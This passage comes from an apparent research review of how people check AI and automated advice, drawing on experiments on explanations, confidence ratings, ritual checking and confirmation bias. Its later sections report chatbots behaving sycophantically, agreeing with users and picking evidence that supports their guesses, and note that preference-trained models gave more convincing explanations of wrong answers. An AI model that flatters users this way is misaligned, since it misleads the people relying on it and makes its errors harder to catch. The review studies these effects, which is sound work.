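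Irons and colleagues conclude that the explanations led people to rely on the AI too much and miss its errors. The calculated rates suggest that this happened mainly because people given explanations were less ready to reject any answer, right or wrong. The groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanations. Their thresholds for rejecting an answer differed far more, at 0.35, 0.07 and 1.16 respectively. These figures come from group averages, and the d′ for the explanations group is uncertain because that group rejected so few right answers.

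The paragraphs saved about 13 seconds per answer, with little sign that people became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is further evidence against using time to measure careful use. However, the paragraphs may reduce accuracy for some kinds of answer. On lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanations. They were also more accurate than those with the paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .08).

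The experiment can't show whether easier checks made people check more often, because the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had barely used the supporting information. In everyday use, some people might read three paragraphs but never open a long document, so the paragraphs would have a larger advantage than in the experiment.

Other research supports the distinction between evidence and explanations. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, source citations and visible inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and people who saw them asked fewer follow-up questions. The explanations were meant to help people assess answers, but they seem to have made people check less and become less sceptical. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations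 that present the case for and against an answer.

### Showing how confident the system is

Designers can also try to direct people's attention by displaying the system's confidence in each recommendation. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested this with 56 psychology students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An automated aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. It was right 24 of the 32 times it recommended a turn. Half the students also saw its confidence rating.

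| | Confidence shown | Not shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right turn advice | 76.2% | 74.5% | .58 |
| Followed wrong turn advice | 60.6% | 51.3% | .27 |

In this table, "right" means correct. Neither difference is significant, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence ratings make people follow more bad advice. With so few participants, it can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction, but it shows no sign of the hoped-for improvement. The rejection rates give an h/f ratio of about 1.7 with the ratings and 1.9 without them. When an aid is correct 75 percent of the time, rejecting some of its recommendations improves accuracy only if the ratio exceeds 3, so both groups would have chosen the better direction more often by following every recommendation.

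The aid's confidence ratings were lower on problems where it made more errors, but the ratings varied much less than its accuracy. On the easiest problems, the aid was never wrong and showed a confidence of 75 to 80 percent. On the hardest, it was wrong 41 percent of the time and showed 65 to 69 percent. Students would have had to recognize that a drop of about ten points separated advice that was always right from advice that was right 59 percent of the time. Even on the hardest problems, they were better off following the aid unless they had another reason to think it was wrong. Students could therefore use a low rating to decide which problems to check more closely, but not to decide whether to reject the advice.

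An earlier experiment in the same paper used a different form of transparency. The researchers changed the aid so that it took the rules of navigation into account, and explained this to 72 students before they started. These students followed more of the correct advice to turn left, which went against the usual rule, than students in a previous study had (61 against 48 percent), and less of the wrong advice (68 against 85 percent). This is what we would expect if they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. But the comparison is between separate studies, without random assignment, and the aid had changed as well as the instructions. Neither experiment measured checking.

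### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Zhu and colleagues define error verifiability as the degree to which an explanation lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct. By this definition, a good explanation helps the reader see the error in a wrong answer and confirm a right one.

To score it, they first record whether a reader would accept or reject the answer without an explanation. That gives four groups of cases: wrong answers that the reader accepts or rejects, and right answers that the reader accepts or rejects. They then measure how often readers who see the explanation reach the correct verdict in each group, and average the four results:

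v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The table applies this to two invented readers. The entries are the shares of correct verdicts after reading the explanation.

| Answer | Verdict without explanation | Attentive reader | Reader who then accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (v_FP) | Accept | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wrong (v_TN) | Reject | 0.80 | 0 |
| Right (v_FN) | Reject | 0.60 | 1 |
| Right (v_TP) | Accept | 0.90 | 1 |
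| Average (v_bal) | | 0.675 | 0.5 |

Someone who accepts everything scores 0.5 however accurate the AI is, and so does someone who rejects everything. The measure therefore doesn't reward scepticism.

A high score still doesn't prove that the explanation helped. Suppose a reader judges each answer twice, and each judgment has an independent 80 percent chance of being correct. The reader would score 0.8 even if the explanation were blank. Researchers would need to compare the score with one from a second judgment made without an explanation. Comparing different explanations of the same answers, as Zhu and colleagues do in part of their work, also reduces this problem.

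Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to 40 mathematics problems. They judged 83.6 percent of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9 percent with one. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that explanations did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped.

The larger experiments used language models as raters instead of human readers. The raters' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students', so the results need confirmation with people. These results suggest that making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily make its errors easier to catch. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the raters caught about 72 percent of one small model's wrong answers in the first group. After the developers trained that model further on which responses people preferred, the raters caught about 60 percent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training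 made explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

Rewriting explanations in simpler language didn't reliably help, and on the arithmetic problems it lowered the score for all three models tested. Adding information worked better. The score rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when a rewriting model compared a mathematical solution with alternative attempts and marked the disagreements, and by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the errors. This supports Fok and Weld's argument, because readers gained from having something new to test the answer against. But checking by a stronger model also makes readers depend partly on that model, whose mistakes would mislead them.

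### Three interventions compared

The most direct comparison of ways to improve reliance on a language model is an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). They randomly assigned 400 people to receive either plain advice from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, or one of three altered versions. One added a disclaimer encouraging people to verify the answer. Another highlighted words the model was uncertain about. The third gave reasoning that implied an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out themselves.

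Participants answered two difficult logical-reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of items in two jars. They gave their own answer first, saw the advice, and answered again. The researchers paid a bonus for accurate answers and chose at random whether each piece of advice was good or bad, which let them measure both overreliance and underreliance.

The interventions reduced overreliance, but they generally made people rely less on good advice too. People became more sceptical without becoming clearly better at telling good advice from bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the reasoning questions. Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance, and people viewed that version less favourably.

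Implying the model's answer instead of stating it helped people keep their own correct answers in both tasks, but people took significantly longer to process the implied answers. The extra time isn't by itself evidence that they checked more, because they needed some of it to work out what the model was recommending.

The disclaimer worked better on the reasoning questions than the record of general warnings elsewhere would suggest. It may have helped because participants could act on it by rereading the question and testing the model's argument step by step. They couldn't check the number of jellybeans in a photograph that way. The researchers chose tasks that a search engine couldn't solve, so none of the three versions could lead anyone to an outside source. The experiment shows how people respond when they have to rely on their own reasoning, but leaves open whether the same disclaimer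 would help someone like Ruth, who could settle her question by opening the right warranty.

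## When does checking become a formality?

Even if Ruth opens the right warranty, she may scroll to the end without taking in the line that excludes liquid damage. This is ritual checking, which means going through steps of verification that can't change the decision. It also happens when a person takes in the evidence but can't act on it, like a clerk who notices that an automated benefits decision used the wrong income but has no authority to reverse it.

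A check can also fail because its evidence is poor, as when participants in the personnel-selection experiment read transcripts that couldn't reveal the planted errors. Ritual checking can fail even when the evidence is excellent, so it is hard to spot from a log. In Ruth's case, the log would show that she opened the right document before she decided.

### Opening every reading and missing the fault

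The most detailed evidence on people who check information without taking it in comes from experiments in Berlin with a simulated spacecraft. The experiments predate today's chatbots, and the "AI" was a simple diagnostic aid. But the researchers knew exactly which information would refute a wrong diagnosis, and they recorded which participants had opened it.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, an alarm came on and an automated aid gave a diagnosis. The student then ordered a repair. Students could check the diagnosis first by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever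 it appeared.

Each fault had its own symptoms, so the researchers could list the steps needed to verify each diagnosis. Most faults required two to four readings, and the most complex also required two test adjustments to the system. The measure of effort was

verification score = necessary steps completed ÷ necessary steps

A student who opened three of four necessary readings before ordering the repair would score 0.75.

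In the first experiment, 42 students had the aid and 14 worked without it. All had passed a test on the system, and the researchers had warned those with the aid that it was not perfect and that they should check it. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to refute it.

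Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. An exact test on these counts gives p of about .02 for the difference between the groups. The students without the aid had practised more, but a loss of skill is unlikely to explain the difference, because those with the aid diagnosed faults about as accurately after using it as before.

Checking still did some good. Students almost never rejected a correct diagnosis, and 24 of the 42 rejected the wrong one, although the check was a formality for the rest. If those 24 then found the right cause, the group's accuracy over the 19 faults was about 98 percent, compared with 95 percent for accepting every diagnosis.

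Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had not completed a significantly larger share of the necessary verification steps than students who missed it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) had found a large difference in an earlier experiment with a similar simulation. On previous faults, people who caught a wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings, while people who missed it had opened 49 percent.

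| Experiment | People with the aid | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Of those, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 (74%) | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 (45%) |

The results probably differ because people in the earlier experiment often skipped steps. They opened 60 percent of the relevant readings on average, so the score could distinguish thorough people from careless ones. In the later experiment, students completed 93.5 percent of the necessary steps while the aid was reliable, so the score could barely separate them. The comparison is rough, because the two scores covered somewhat different sets of readings and only six people caught the error in the earlier experiment. But it suggests that an employer who makes everyone complete every step may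 no longer be able to tell from the log who is checking properly.

People may also do the easy part of a check but skip the important part. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one version of the aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. On the most complex faults, most students with this version opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the test adjustments, which they needed to tell two possible diagnoses apart. Counting only the readings they opened would not have shown that their checks were incomplete.

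### Did people overlook the evidence or dismiss it?

One explanation is that people look at the evidence while their attention is elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people who monitored automated systems too little or followed their wrong advice, and proposed attention as the common cause of both. They found that monitoring gets worse when other tasks compete for attention, in experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't prevent this. The students in the life-support experiments had other tasks, but the experiments didn't vary how many, so they don't test whether competing tasks make monitoring worse.

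The rival explanation is that people see the contrary evidence but discount it because they trust the aid more. Doubting a reading isn't absurd when sensors can fail, although Manzey and colleagues say the readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis.

Students who caught the error looked at each reading for longer than they had on earlier faults, as if something had surprised them, while those who missed it took about the usual time. The students who missed it may not have noticed the contradiction, but they could also have seen the reading and quickly dismissed it.

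In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had skipped necessary steps. The other five had completed them all, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. The fifth student remembered the contrary evidence but had accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

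These answers favour inattention over discounting, but they come from five people and describe memories formed after the decision. A student who saw the low flow and explained it away might have remembered it as normal a moment later.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Someone who discounts the readings might do better after learning how often the aid is wrong, while someone who doesn't register them would more likely benefit from having to use them, for instance by writing down the nitrogen flow before the diagnosis appears.

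### How rare errors feed the habit

A person who checks a good system will nearly always find that it was right. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report on the same 88 students, describes how this could lead to carelessness. Each correct answer raises people's trust, and the more they trust the system, the less effort they put into checking it. Because the system is usually right, checking less usually does no harm, so they check even less. An error lowers their trust and leads them to check more.

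The evidence that errors restore checking is fairly good. Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not yet seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure later opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92 percent. Their trust recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to check more than the others.

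The evidence that people check less as an aid keeps being right is weaker. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The difference isn't significant, and it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Students also didn't open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. Manzey and colleagues point out that the habit of checking less may take months or years to form at work, while their longest sessions with the aid lasted about two hours.

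People can check very little from the start if a system seems dependable. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 people ten seconds per round to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit on a map. An aid recommended a pair, and a button displayed the distances behind its recommendation. During 50 rounds in which the aid was always right, participants hardly ever pressed the button. In the next 200 rounds, when the aid was right 80 percent of the time, they still seldom pressed it for correct recommendations but did so more often for wrong ones. They could see the map, so they may have checked when a recommendation looked odd. Everyone had the perfect aid first, so the increase could partly reflect experience with the task. (The study's main comparison was between people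 with different variants of a gene, a result that its authors say needs replication.)

Not pressing the button to check recommendations did no harm in the first 50 rounds, because every recommendation was correct. Following them all would have given 100 percent accuracy, but participants chose correctly in only about 94 percent of those rounds. Their mistakes came from rejecting correct advice or running out of time, so making them more suspicious could have led to more mistakes.

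Experience with errors may also protect people only against the same kind of error. Bahner and colleagues told all participants that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it twice raised no alarm for a real fault. When the aid later missed another fault, 80 percent of those who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail. The next time this happened, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, so the first group seems to have learned from one real failure what it had not learned from the warning. But the training made no difference to how many people accepted a wrong diagnosis. Likewise, someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference may start checking references but still accept its figures.

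These experiments partly qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following wrong advice. Instructions did little, but experiencing a wrong diagnosis reduced the problem without eliminating it.

People can miss rare errors even when they are paying attention. In visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. One reason is that the best threshold for rejecting an answer rises as errors become rarer. The table shows the best threshold for an invented checker with a d′ of 2, using the same assumptions as before.

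| Wrong answers | Cost of missing an error, compared with rejecting a right answer | Wrong answers rejected (h) | Right answers rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | The same | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 times as high | 74% | 9% |

The checker can tell right from wrong equally well in every row. In the second row, they miss nine out of ten errors because catching more would mean rejecting too many right answers. In ritual checking, by contrast, the person no longer uses the evidence, so d′ falls towards zero. Raising the stakes should help the checker in the second row, who can lower their threshold for rejecting answers, but someone who isn't using the evidence will only reject more answers at random.

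### When the evidence can't change the decision

Even a careful person's check can become a formality if nothing happens when they find an error. Ibrahim and colleagues note that organisations which treat AI systems as authoritative can signal that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. Rules that require human review don't necessarily solve this. An agency can formally comply by having a benefits clerk sign every decision, even if she can't see the applicant's records, has 30 seconds per case, or needs a manager's permission to disagree. Training her to spot errors won't help if she already spots them and the agency sends out the payments unchanged.

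Rules that require a second person to check can fail for a related reason. Suppose two nurses must verify the dose of a high-risk medicine, and each would miss 10 percent of errors when working alone. If they calculate the dose separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent of errors (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose the first nurse announces the result, and the second simply goes along with it half the time. The share of errors that gets past both nurses rises to

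0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%

The paperwork would show two signatures in both cases, but the second nurse's check would be far less useful. Although these figures are invented, the life-support experiment shows a similar gap between working out an answer alone and checking a supplied one.

People who form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer can still abandon that judgment, as some participants did in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues. So someone also has to compare the two answers and have the authority to act when they differ.

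Approving an AI agent's actions can also become a formality. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with limited supervision, may ask its user for permission before it runs a command. If the user can't tell what the command will do, or if refusing it halts the whole job, the user may approve it just to keep the job going. A user who turns these requests off but watches the agent's work and interrupts when something goes wrong could catch more errors than one who approves 200 commands a day without reading them.

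### How to tell a ritual check from a useful one

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a check is a formality, because most of the output may deserve approval. If an AI is right 99 percent of the time, someone reviewing 1,000 of its answers should approve about 990 of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (out of 10) | Right answers rejected (out of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
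| Ines | 8 | 2 | 99% |
| Marc | 0 | 10 | 99% |

Ines and Marc have the same approval rate, and each overrules the AI ten times. Ines's rejections are nearly all justified, while Marc's are all mistakes. Most of the difference between them shows up only in the ten answers the AI got wrong, and a manager who looked at a few dozen decisions would probably see none of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in the AI's answers.

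A check may also find few errors because it deters carelessness. An employee who drafts letters with a chatbot may read them more closely if a colleague will review them. The colleague would then find little to correct, and someone who only counted corrections might cancel a review that was working. To test this, a company could choose half of the letters at random, tell employees in advance that those will be reviewed, and compare the number of errors in the two halves as submitted.

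But deterrence works only on the employee who passes on the chatbot's draft, not when a user checks a chatbot's answer alone, because the chatbot has already written that answer. Deterrence also depends on the employee believing that the reviewer might notice a mistake, so it stops working once everyone knows that the reviewer signs whatever arrives.

The life-support experiments suggest two ways to look for inattention directly. Researchers can compare how long a person spends on evidence that contradicts the AI and on evidence that supports it. If the times are the same, the person may not be taking the evidence in, although an expert might recognise a contradiction at a glance. Researchers can also ask the person, immediately after the decision, what they saw. This works best as an occasional surprise, because people who expect the question will probably pay more attention than usual.

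Neither method would reveal the benefits clerk's problem, because she pauses over the wrong income and remembers it. An investigator could detect it only by following the cases in which she objected and counting how many decisions changed.

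## Do people look for support or for errors?

Someone who reads the evidence carefully and is free to act on it can still miss an error by looking only for evidence that agrees with the AI. In a confirmatory check, a person looks for evidence that the answer is right, and in a falsifying check, for evidence that it is wrong. For example, Ruth's chatbot said that her phone's warranty covers water damage. She could search for "phone warranty covers water damage", which might bring up advertisements for water-resistant phones and spill insurance, along with forum posts by people whose claims succeeded. Or she could reason that if the chatbot were wrong, the warranty would probably exclude liquid damage, and check its exclusions for the word "liquid".

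Both checks take a minute or two, and a log might record them as the same amount of effort. But searching for the claim would probably turn up something that seemed to support it even if the chatbot were wrong, whereas the exclusions would read differently if it were wrong. Looking for errors isn't the same as being sceptical, because it can also support an answer. If the exclusions don't mention liquid, Ruth has a good reason to believe the chatbot.

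### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known evidence that people look for support comes from a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. They announced the rule once they felt highly confident.

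A typical student might guess that the numbers go up by two, try 8, 10, 12, and be told that they fit the rule. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every set that goes up by two fits that rule, so the student could try hundreds of them without learning that the guess was too narrow. Trying 2, 4, 7 would expose the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess. Of the 29 students, only six got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any.

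Wason also scored how the students tested their ideas. They had written down a reason for choosing each set. He compared each reason with that set and all later ones, then divided the number of conflicts by the number of matches. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who weren't.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that trying to disprove one's own guess leads to the truth. The successful students also tried more sets before announcing a rule (8.0 against 3.7 on average), so they put in more effort. And because Wason compared each reason with later sets, a student who switched from one guess to another could score highly without ever trying to prove a guess wrong.

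### When looking for support is good enough

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that Wason's students were using a "positive test strategy", trying cases where their hypothesis predicted a yes. This isn't the same as avoiding refutation, because the answer could be no. Whether a positive test can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows this for the hypothesis "goes up by two".

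| True rule | Trying sets that go up by two | Trying sets that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Never exposes the mistake | Can expose it (2, 4, 7 fits) |
| Three even numbers | Can expose it (1, 3, 5 doesn't fit) | Can expose it (4, 6, 2 fits) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Can expose it (1, 3, 5 doesn't fit) | Never exposes the mistake |

Wason deliberately chose a rule for which positive tests, meaning sets that fit the student's guess, never work. If the rule had been consecutive even numbers, a student who tried only sets that didn't fit the guess would have gone wrong instead.

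The same reasoning applies to AI output. Suppose a city has 60 museums, and a chatbot lists four that are free on Sundays. One of the four actually charges, and the list leaves out one museum that is free. Checking the listed museums can reveal the one that charges, but finding the missing one requires checking the other 56. A single check therefore has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the mistake on the list and a 1 in 56 chance of finding the one off it. Klayman and Ha argue more generally that positive tests are an efficient way to gather information when the thing in question is rare.

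What to check also depends on what the person needs. A visitor who wants to go to one listed museum only has to check that museum, but someone writing a guide to every free museum has to look for museums the list left out.

A confirmatory check of an AI answer is good enough when a wrong answer would fail it. If a chatbot quotes a sentence from a report, searching the report for those words will almost certainly expose an invented quotation. Putting a chatbot's solution back into an equation works for the same reason. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, a wrong answer could pass a confirmatory check. People who looked for support could find French Guiana at the top of a ranking of forest per person, but they needed to ask whether it was a country.

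People may not have to try to refute their first idea. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the number puzzle in which Tweney and colleagues labelled each set "DAX" if it followed Wason's rule and "MED" if it didn't, instead of saying yes or no. People solved this version much more often, although they made even fewer tests that they expected to fail. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for examples of each. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* also notes that solving the puzzle doesn't strictly require disconfirmation. Someone checking an AI's answer might therefore do as well by looking for support for a rival answer as by trying to refute the AI's.

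### Searching with an answer in mind

People sometimes build their existing beliefs into their search terms. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, including the health effects of caffeine and the future of crime rates, and then had them write a search term for each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way, if any, each term leaned. "Caffeine health risks", for example, leans towards caffeine being harmful. Between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned, depending on the topic, and those terms tended to match what the person already believed.

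The correlations were small, from 0.13 to 0.24. When another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation rose to 0.34. Only 8 percent of them said they wrote their search term to confirm a belief, so most people seem to do this unintentionally.

The wording of a search matters because search engines return results that match it. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their search terms. In a separate test, the researchers showed everyone the same page of results but told different people that it came from different terms. Beliefs then didn't differ (p = .52), so the effect seems to come from the results rather than the wording itself. Answers from ChatGPT-3.5, an old model, had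 a similar effect even though they mentioned the opposing view.

Searching a second time didn't loosen people's prior beliefs. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people search for information on caffeine in their own words and asked half of them to search again. The correlation between their beliefs before and after searching was 0.58 with one search and 0.73 with two. The difference wasn't significant (p = .08), but it was in the opposite direction from what we'd expect if more searching loosened prior beliefs. If a study measured effort by counting searches, the second group would score twice as high.

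Asking people to think about the opposite search helped somewhat. Among people assigned to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, the gap in beliefs afterwards was 1.67 points on a seven-point scale. It fell to 0.87 points when they first considered how the opposite term might have changed their beliefs. Changing a chatbot to give balanced rather than narrow answers also affected the beliefs of people who asked it about age and mental ability, and they rated the two kinds of answer as about equally useful.

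None of these experiments measured whether people reached the right conclusion. Balanced results can be a disadvantage when one side is wrong, because they make the weaker case look credible. The participants also weren't checking an AI's answer. If they had been, their search terms might have reflected the AI's claim rather than their own beliefs. Someone who copies a chatbot's mistaken claim into a search engine builds the mistake into the search, even if they had no opinion beforehand.

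### Chatbots that supply the support

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. When people check an idea by discussing it with a chatbot, the chatbot may therefore select the supporting evidence for them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies how this affects a person who has no confirmation bias.

Suppose someone sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers that go up by two", while the true rule is "even numbers", and that 10 possible sets fit the guess and 100 fit the true rule. A chatbot that picked at random from the sets that fit the true rule would show 8, 10, 12 one time in 10 if the guess were right, and one time in 100 if the rule were "even numbers". A person who assumes the chatbot picks this way should multiply the odds in favour of the guess by ten each time they see a set that fits it. But a sycophantic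 chatbot picks 8, 10, 12 because it matches what the person said, and would do so under either rule, so the example gives no information about which rule is true.

Batista and Griffiths express the general result as

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a possible rule, d₀ is the original evidence and d₁ is the chatbot's example. The average covers all the guesses people might offer, weighted by how likely each is given the evidence, and all the examples the chatbot might return. Each person becomes surer of their own guess, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

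They tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then saw another set of numbers from the chatbot. The chatbot always chose the sets, but its instructions varied.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
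| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as people whose chatbot was told to support their guess. The clearest difference was between the ordinary chatbot and the random list (p below .001), though Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned that comparison. The most people dropped out of the random-list group before the final confidence rating (16 percent), but that is too few to explain the difference. Discovery rates didn't differ significantly between people who saw examples chosen to fit their guess and people who saw examples chosen to conflict with it (p = .143).

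More people found the rule after seeing random examples than after seeing examples chosen to conflict with their guess. A conflicting example shows people that their guess is wrong, but they still have to find a better one. Similarly, people who reject an AI's answer to an open question still have to find a better answer.

The puzzle exaggerates the danger in one respect. Almost any natural guess after 2, 4, 6 is narrower than the actual rule, "even numbers", and examples that fit a guess can't reveal that it is too narrow. Participants also couldn't propose their own sets, so the experiment shows how a sycophantic source affects people, not how people choose to check.

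### When the AI agrees with the person

An AI can also confirm a person's mistake by making the same one, even without sycophancy. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) uses Rosenbacke's term for this, false confirmation. In Rosenbacke's study, medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none of them changed a wrong judgment after the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. RAIR and RSR leave out these cases.

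Rosbach and colleagues tested for false confirmation among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated again with an AI's prediction on the screen. When the AI's prediction was close to an expert's mistaken first estimate, the expert's final estimate tended to be closer to the AI's.

This fits confirmation bias, but a similar result could occur without it. An expert who ignored the AI and repeated a first estimate of 40 percent would finish close to the AI whenever the AI also estimated about 40 percent. It would be stronger evidence of bias if experts gave the AI's advice more weight when it agreed with them, and Rosbach and colleagues report that the experts weighted agreeing and disagreeing advice differently.

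They also set a timer for half of the images, expecting time pressure to make the bias worse. The experts relied on the AI more when they were hurried, but the link between agreement and reliance weakened. They may have followed the AI more uniformly because they had less time to compare its figure with their own. If so, giving people more time could reduce their overall reliance but make them more likely to choose which advice to accept based on their own first opinion.

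People also spend less time on a decision when the AI agrees with them. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, gave 81 people short descriptions of symptoms and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses. A recorded AI voice then agreed or disagreed according to a script, and participants chose again.

| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
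| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.46 to 5.42 | 4.42 to 4.34 |
| Seconds to the final choice | 2.7 | 6.0 |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see confirmation bias in these results, mainly because agreement raised confidence much more than disagreement lowered it. But an unbiased person could respond the same way. Suppose the person is right 60 percent of the time and the AI 70 percent, their mistakes are unrelated, and the two wrong options are equally tempting. When they agree, they are right about 88 percent of the time, so the person's confidence should rise by 28 points. When they disagree, the AI's diagnosis is right about 54 percent of the time and the person's about 35 percent. The person should then switch to the AI's diagnosis, and their confidence should be only 6 points lower than before.

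In the experiment, people who switched diagnoses became slightly more confident (by 0.24 points), and people who kept theirs became slightly less confident (by 0.36). Those who kept theirs may have discounted the AI unfairly or had good reason to trust their own answer. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so we can't tell which, and the experiment can't measure appropriate reliance. Participants took longer when the AI disagreed with them, which supports the idea that agreement reduces scrutiny. But they couldn't look anything up, and they may just have needed longer to decide whether to switch.

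### Reading arguments for both answers

If people tend to look for support for one answer, they may do better when they also see the case for the other. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people and hard two-option questions on medicine, law and Lojban. Everyone gave a first answer and then questioned GPT-3.5, an early chatbot, for as long as they liked. The model's direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. The instructions suggested ways to question the chatbot, such as asking about each answer in a fresh conversation.

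| | Read both arguments | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Movement towards the model's guess (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Overall accuracy was four points higher when people read both arguments, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy did improve on questions where the model's guess was wrong (p below .001), though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis. They found no matching loss when the guess was right. If accuracy on those questions didn't change, the four-point overall difference would correspond to a gain of about 16 points on the questions with wrong guesses, which made up a quarter of the total.

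People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's guess, by 1.07 rather than 1.60 in log-odds. For someone who starts at 50 percent, that means ending at about 74 percent rather than 83 percent. If the arguments had helped people tell right guesses from wrong ones, they should have reduced this movement mostly when the guess was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no significant difference in the reduction between right and wrong guesses (p = .48).

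The gain in accuracy could therefore come from general scepticism. Accuracy depends only on which answer a person finds more likely, so someone who is 74 percent sure of a right guess scores the same as someone who is 83 percent sure. People who move less towards every guess could then be misled by fewer wrong guesses without losing accuracy on most right ones.

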